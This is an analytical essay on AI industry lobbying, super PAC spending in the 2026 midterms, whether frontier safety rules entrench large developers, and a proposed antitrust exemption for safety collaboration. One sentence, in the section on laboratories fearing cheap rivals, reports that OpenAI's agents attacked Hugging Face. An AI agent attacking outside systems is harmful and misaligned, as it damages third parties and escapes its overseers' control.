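A company's lobbying budget doesn't show which legal duties it supports. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* lists federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025 as $5.8 million for Meta, $1.9 million for Nvidia (up from $80,000 a year earlier), $1.01 million for Anthropic and $920,000 for OpenAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures were company records, and Anthropic was then supporting a state law that trade associations opposed. These sums cover all the issues each company lobbies on, including chip exports and taxes.

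### The push for federal preemption

A company that wants uniform rules can ask Congress to override state laws. The effect on safety would depend on what replaces them. A federal law with the same duties would spare companies some duplicate paperwork, while a ban on state rules with no federal rules in their place would leave most developers with no binding duties in the United States.

Congress came close to the second option in the summer of 2025, when Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, then withdrew within a day. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

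Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and the Software & Information Industry Association immediately cited it in arguing for a single national framework. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't repeal those laws, and a week later Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

### Campaign money and the November 2026 elections

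AI companies, their leaders and their investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws, mostly through super PACs. These groups can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

Leading the Future, the largest network favoring lighter state regulation, began in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, the same amount the Brockmans gave together. The rival Public First network wants binding rules for frontier developers. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that Anthropic's first donation to the network's non-profit arm was $20 million, and Gage puts the total at $40 million. Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its donations on elections, but Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network's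 super PACs.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis for The Intercept. They spent 42% of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future had made him its first target, so his defeat was the industry's clearest success, although Bores said the spending had helped draw attention to AI.

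Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's figures, reports that the network had spent only $7.4 million on these races by 26 October, mostly on safe seats, and still had $34 million. A group that backs candidates in safe seats can claim a high success rate without changing any result. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows this with the cryptocurrency group that Leading the Future took as its model, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

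The day after the election, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for Transformer, that the industry's groups had failed and that those favouring safety rules had "won big". He wrote that Leading the Future had lost the only competitive race it entered, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Gage counts three competitive races, including House races in Montana and North Carolina, and says the network lost them all. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the South Carolina race was the biggest general-election bet by any AI super PAC.

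Hashim's verdict on the industry's groups is fair, but "won big" overstates the other side's success. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, so party mattered more than a candidate's views on AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role but attributes it to anger about data centres, and voters who oppose a nearby data centre may have no opinion about safety frameworks.

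The groups that wanted more regulation also seem to have spent more. Gage counts $44.4 million of direct spending by those groups and $27.9 million by groups on Leading the Future's side. The $27.9 million may be incomplete, because Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies and it isn't clear how much of that the count includes. A watchdog alleges that sending the money this way broke disclosure rules.

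Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support, which will directly affect the next round of lobbying. Hashim expects legislators to fear the industry's money less and to pass mandatory testing early in 2027, with a narrower override of state law than the industry wanted. Trump would still have to sign the bill. Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

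## Whether the rules entrench the largest developers

Leading the Future argues that AI regulation entrenches dominant companies. A rule does this if it makes those companies harder to challenge, intentionally or not. Regulatory capture is a different charge, that the regulated firms shaped a rule for their own benefit. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a company can lobby for a rule that fails to hold back its rivals, and a rule that no company wanted can still drive small firms out of a market.

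### Four ways a rule could protect the leaders

The simplest way the rules could entrench large developers is by imposing a fixed cost. If compliance costs $5 million a year, the figure given earlier, a developer that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales needs another $25 million in sales to cover it. A laboratory with $50 billion in annual revenue sells that much in under five hours, while a startup may need years.

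California's revenue test spares most startups this problem, but the EU has no such test. Even in Europe, compliance is a small part of what a developer near the frontier spends. Renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the prices assumed earlier, so $5 million for compliance adds less than 4%. Konwinski (2026) points out in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the most capable models, the largest computing clusters and many of the best researchers are increasingly inside a few closed laboratories. Much of that concentration came before these laws took effect, so the rules can't have caused it. They could still make it slightly worse, since startups have to pay legal costs on top of computing costs.

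A large company may also support an expensive rule because the expense burdens its competitors. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. A rule that costs the laboratory with $50 billion in sales $5 million would still increase its profit if the rule raised those sales by more than 0.05%, at the same margin of 20 cents per dollar. A company's willingness to pay for a rule is therefore weak evidence of good faith.

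Backing a rule to gain a competitive advantage works only if the rule hurts rivals more than its backer, and SB 53 would be a poor choice for that purpose. Google can pay to meet the law's full requirements as easily as Anthropic can, most startups aren't subject to them, and the Chinese laboratories that undercut both companies on price have mostly ignored even the EU's rules.

Standards can favor the companies that wrote them even when complying costs little. The EU Code calls for documents and tests that the leading laboratories had already developed, so a newcomer has to learn what its competitors already know. The tests may also not fit how the newcomer works. For example, a test that assumes the developer runs its model on its own servers suits OpenAI better than it suits a laboratory that publishes weights. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports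 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body, and that critics fear it could leave out open-source developers and smaller competitors.

Public disclosure helps newcomers, however. The leading laboratories spent years developing their safety frameworks, and SB 53 requires them to publish these frameworks, which any startup can then copy. METR has also published an example that a new company could adapt. And since the state laws let developers set their own thresholds, a newcomer doesn't have to adopt Anthropic's.

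Uncertainty about future rules can hurt a startup before it owes any duties. An investor who expects a startup to be worth $200 million, but sees a 20% chance that a new rule will halve its value, should value it at $180 million. An established laboratory may face the same rule, but it can pay for its next model out of revenue. Clear thresholds reduce this uncertainty. Investors can tell from SB 53 that a company with $50 million in revenue owes at most the basic duties. The federal order that made Anthropic pull two models in June gave them much less information about what to expect.

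### What happened after the EU's privacy law

The frontier laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The closest evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018 and made it riskier and more expensive to handle personal data.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for jobs such as showing advertisements and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and the researchers calculate that this raised the relative concentration of the vendor market by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

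Economists usually measure concentration like this:

concentration = sum of the squares of all market shares

Suppose one large vendor has 60 customers and two small ones have 20 each. Concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, is 0.44. If the large vendor falls to 57 customers and the small ones to 14 each, total use drops by 15% but concentration rises to about 0.50. The large vendor loses customers but gains share because the small ones lose more. A more concentrated market therefore doesn't prove that a rule was good for the leader's business.

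In a 2020 presentation, Johnson and colleagues suggested that privacy rules might favor large vendors because they have more resources for compliance and because websites may prefer their better products. They also found that the changes in vendor use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinized most.

The evidence on apps is more worrying. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the arrival of new apps fell by half, in addition to the loss of about a third of available apps mentioned earlier. Using a model of the market's long-run state with and without the GDPR, they estimated that the law reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third.

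*Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, reports that the entry of new apps fell by 47% and the number of successful new apps by more than 40%. If the law had discouraged only bad ideas, the number of successes would hardly have changed. Apparently developers and investors can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of attempts also prevents nearly half of the successes. The same is probably true of AI startups.

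*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%.

Such a comparison can overstate the damage if investors moved their money to the United States. Suppose Europe and the United States each start with 100 deals, and five of Europe's move to the United States. Europe has lost 5% of its deals but now has almost 10% fewer than the United States. The study also covers only the first few months, when investors knew least about how regulators would apply the law. It is still the best evidence for the fourth mechanism, because it measures how investors behaved when a broad new rule arrived.

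These results don't carry over directly to frontier AI, mainly because the GDPR had no size threshold comparable to the one in California's law. The GDPR relaxed some record-keeping for organisations with fewer than 250 staff, but most of its duties applied to a student with one app as well as to Google. California's law puts its full duties on a handful of very rich companies and exempts the kind of people whose apps disappeared in 2018.

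The comparison with the GDPR is closer in Europe, where the AI Act's basic duties apply to developers of general-purpose models whatever their revenue, and the maximum fines are similar. But far fewer companies train such models than handle personal data, and an app developer who uses someone else's model normally has none of these duties.

A size threshold also doesn't stop customers from choosing larger suppliers. Websites dropped small vendors partly because the GDPR could make the websites themselves liable. A bank that buys an AI model isn't legally responsible for its supplier's safety framework, so it has less reason to avoid small suppliers. But a cautious bank may still ask to see a framework, and an exempt startup might not have one. The startup could write one voluntarily, but it would then lose some of the benefit of the exemption.

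### A model of the open-source exemption

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to examine how developers might respond to rules about openness. One company develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for users such as hospitals. A regulator sets an openness threshold, and the developer pays a penalty if its model falls below it. The penalty represents the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from. The two companies agree how to split the revenue, the developer decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

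In the model, the developer's payoff is:

payoff = (εω + δ(1 − ω))q − aω − cq(1 − ω) − penalty, if ω is below the threshold

Here ω is openness, from 0 to 1, and a is the model's quality before the specialist improves it. The improved quality is q, which also equals the revenue. The developer's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, its reputational gain from an open one is ε, and c is the cost of running the model. The specialist's best choice is:

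q = a + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) ÷ 2

A more open model is easier to improve, but the developer earns less from it directly. The table applies these formulas to a strong developer (a = 1) and a weak one (a = 0.2), with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.3 and c = 0.1. These values are illustrative, and fixing δ leaves out the bargaining. Selling access through an API counts as an openness of 0.1, and the regulator's threshold is 0.5.

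| Developer | Openness | Developer's payoff before any penalty | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Strong | 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.76 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the strong developer pays it and keeps its model closed, because it still earns 0.20. The weak developer would lose money that way, so it opens its model and earns 0.03, and its specialist gains. With a penalty of 0.4, the strong developer would lose money whether or not it opened its model, so it withdraws the model and the specialist gets nothing. In this example, the rule harms welfare when the penalty exceeds what the developer could earn from a closed model and an open model would also lose money.

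This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' general finding that a model's initial performance determines whether a higher penalty or a higher threshold will change the developer's decision. It also suggests that an open-source exemption can let a weaker developer avoid a fixed cost. Real compliance costs are much too small to make a leading laboratory withdraw a profitable model. But the game has only one developer, so it can't show whether a rule would help that developer keep out a rival.

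### A model of compulsory disclosure

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes competition between an established developer and a later rival over two periods. In the first, the established developer sets its fee and decides how much technical information to publish. A business, such as the maker of a coding tool, adapts the developer's model and learns from using it. In the second, the rival arrives, and the business can stay or switch. The published information makes the rival's model easier to adopt, but experience with the old model gives the business a reason to stay.

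The established developer's best strategy depends on how much the business learns:

| Learning from use | Fee | Openness | Does the business stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Full | No |
| Moderate | High | Restricted | Yes |
| Strong | Low | Partial | Yes |

When learning is strong, the established developer charges little at first because it expects to earn the money back later. If a law requires full openness, the newcomer becomes so attractive that the established developer can't keep the business as a customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. It raises the fee at once, and the business may then do less to adapt the model, even though openness has made adapting it easier.

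Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when the harm in the first period exceeds the benefit of easier switching in the second. If the higher fee reduces welfare by 10 units and easier switching adds 6, the law reduces welfare by 4 overall. Outside the trap, the law improves welfare or leaves it unchanged. The trap can also disappear if the business can carry its experience over to the new model.

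Even inside the trap, the established developer loses its customer to the newcomer, so the law doesn't entrench it. The harm comes from higher prices before the newcomer arrives. Current law also requires far less than full openness. A safety framework published under SB 53 contains little about how to adapt a model, and the EU's documentation for firms that build on a model doesn't have to be public. Both effects are therefore probably much weaker under these laws.

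### The charge that laboratories fear cheap rivals

Accusations of regulatory capture grew in 2026 as Chinese open-weight models improved. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observed that big American laboratories were warning of risk just as these cheaper models reduced their commercial advantage.

The timing of Amodei's proposals proves little about whether he was motivated by safety or by competition. He argued for regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023, and published his plan for mandatory testing in June 2026, a month before Kimi K3 came out. He could have seen cheap competition coming, since DeepSeek had alarmed investors in January 2025. But OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in 2026, which would have made people who cared only about safety more worried too.

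OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter that Willison dates to 28 July, was signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. Many presumably own shares in their employers, but few would have helped write their company's lobbying strategy.

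Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading laboratories "a cartel by any other name" that was using fear to bend competition rules. He made the accusation in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* the day after Amodei's September essay. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them and decide how fast the technology advances.

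Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit-rating agencies an official status without publishing criteria for anyone else to earn it. Only three agencies still had that status 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

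The rating agencies are a slightly less clear case, because the SEC admitted four more firms before mergers brought the number back to three. Their history is also relevant mainly to evaluators. If a government authorises a few private testers, as Amodei's plan would allow, those testers could become entrenched and go easy on the laboratories that pay them. Gomez's charge against the laboratories more closely matches the case of the carmakers, who used a safety argument to control other people's businesses.

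Gomez has a commercial interest in this debate. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he had urged governments to "back champions" instead of spreading their resources. At the time, Cohere was buying the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal that would value the combined firm at around $20 billion. Cohere sells itself as an alternative to the large American developers, so it gains if governments distrust them, though this doesn't make Gomez wrong about who should write the rules.

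### How Amodei answers

Amodei had already replied to the general charge on X in August, writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the size exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, and said the testing process Anthropic supports would be more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones. He argued that AI concentrates power because bigger models work better, that open weights only shift that power towards whoever has the most chips, and that fair institutions can take some of that power away.

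He says SB 53 completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold, but smaller frontier developers still owe the basic duties. His June plan for mandatory testing also mentions a compute threshold but no revenue threshold, so a startup could fall under it. He is right, though, that a rule covering only the biggest companies can hardly burden small ones more.

He also says that Anthropic's preferred way of pacing would limit the very best models without constraining those that are catching up. The arithmetic supports him at first. If the leaders have a six-month lead and progress at half their normal speed, a challenger at full speed closes the gap in:

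6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months

Pacing helps challengers reach the frontier but may protect the leaders after that. Once a challenger catches up, the limit applies to it too, so it can match the leaders but not overtake them. It therefore can't win customers from an established company in the most obvious way, by offering a much better model. The leaders' brands, data centers and long contracts would then count for more.

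Open-weight developers have some reason for suspicion, since Anthropic also wants a crackdown on distillation, which would hurt cheaper rivals. But critics sometimes ignore a proposal's terms. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complains that some defenders of open models keep objecting to a bill even when told that it does not restrict open models in practice and imposes expensive requirements on closed laboratories.

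### The antitrust exemption bill

Gomez's word "cartel" refers to a real legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". As Lawfare explains, courts usually either condemn an agreement automatically, as they do with price-fixing, or weigh its benefits and harms. Safety isn't a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society said that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

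An agreement between laboratories to delay their next models could carry antitrust risk. Lawfare suggests that concern about this risk may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the federal antitrust agencies in May for guidance on AI safety collaboration. At the end of the previous administration, the agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

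On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It came seven weeks before Amodei's essay, in which, Mills reports, he asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The bill covers more than conversations:

| | Sharing information or help | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
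|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only to deal with listed security risks | Only to reduce those risks |
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | In writing, beforehand |
| Approval needed | No | No |
| Explicit ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts | Yes | No |
| Who has to prove good faith and purpose | The companies | The companies |

The risks listed in the July bill include help with weapons, loss of control, AI that improves itself dangerously, and theft or distillation by China and other hostile states. Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) mentions distillation in its headline, so the bill is partly aimed at methods that lower-cost rivals allegedly use. An earlier version from June, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, referred to exchanging information to coordinate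 strategies for delay, while the July bill protects the agreements themselves.

Just Security argues that the bill would remove a legal uncertainty that deters useful cooperation while keeping safeguards against anticompetitive behavior. ACT, the app developers' association, made a similar point in a statement released by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

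The bill has safeguards against abuse of the protection it gives companies. A company loses that protection if more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had a purpose other than the one the bill protects, so a disguised price-fixing deal would fail in court. Private parties can still sue over anything the bill doesn't exempt, and the Attorney General can seek to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the risks the bill lists overall.

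An agreement to slow down could save the companies a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, so a pact that let it spend a tenth less would save about $1 billion. Customers would wait longer for better models. Competitors outside the pact would gain time to catch up, but they could lose access to models they build on. The bill lets companies agree to limit the *use* of AI, and its explicit ban on boycotts doesn't cover such agreements. Several laboratories could jointly cut off a startup that builds on their models and say they suspected distillation for China. If the startup sued, the laboratories would have to prove their purpose, but the startup might run out of money before the trial.

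Secrecy adds to this problem, because the Justice Department would have to withhold the companies' notices from the public and could use them only to decide whether to go to court. A startup that suddenly lost access might never learn that its suppliers had agreed to cut it off. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its introduction, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

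### Judging a rule apart from its sponsor

A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came to support limits on them. The limits were a good idea, even though DuPont was well placed to sell the replacements. People with sincere motives can also support bad rules. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still doesn't want him to set the pace.

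For each measure that critics have called self-serving, the table shows who bears its burden and whether a newcomer needs the leading developers' cooperation. Outsiders can check both, though they can't observe motives.

| Measure | Who bears most of the burden | Could a newcomer comply without the leaders' help? | Safety case on its merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks under SB 53 | The largest developers | Yes | Outsiders can check what companies promised |
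| Amodei's mandatory testing | Anyone above a compute threshold | Yes, if testers are independent and have time | Testing could catch dangerous abilities before release |
| A crackdown on distillation | Developers trying to catch up | Only by training without a leader's outputs | It could slow the spread of dangerous abilities |
| Agreements to delay models | The companies that agree, and their customers | It isn't bound, but could lose access | Developers would have more time to fix faults |

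SB 53 clearly does not entrench the largest developers. Mandatory testing should not either, provided that small companies get their results as quickly as Google does, because a wait of several months would hurt a company with one product much more than a company with dozens. The crackdown on distillation is the most suspect of the three because it affects the leading developers' competitors, though that doesn't refute the argument about authoritarian governments.

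Governments can also accept a proposal from AI companies but change who controls it. The heads of the AI companies proposed a shared system of standards at the G7 summit in June. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the proposal and adding governments and civil society to the process. Chen's *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for safety legislation that doesn't shield the leading companies from competition.

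Congress could do the same with the exemption bill by extending the ban on boycotts to agreements to delay, giving each agreement an end date, and publishing the notices once the danger has passed. A laboratory that only wanted time to make its models safer would lose little by accepting these conditions.
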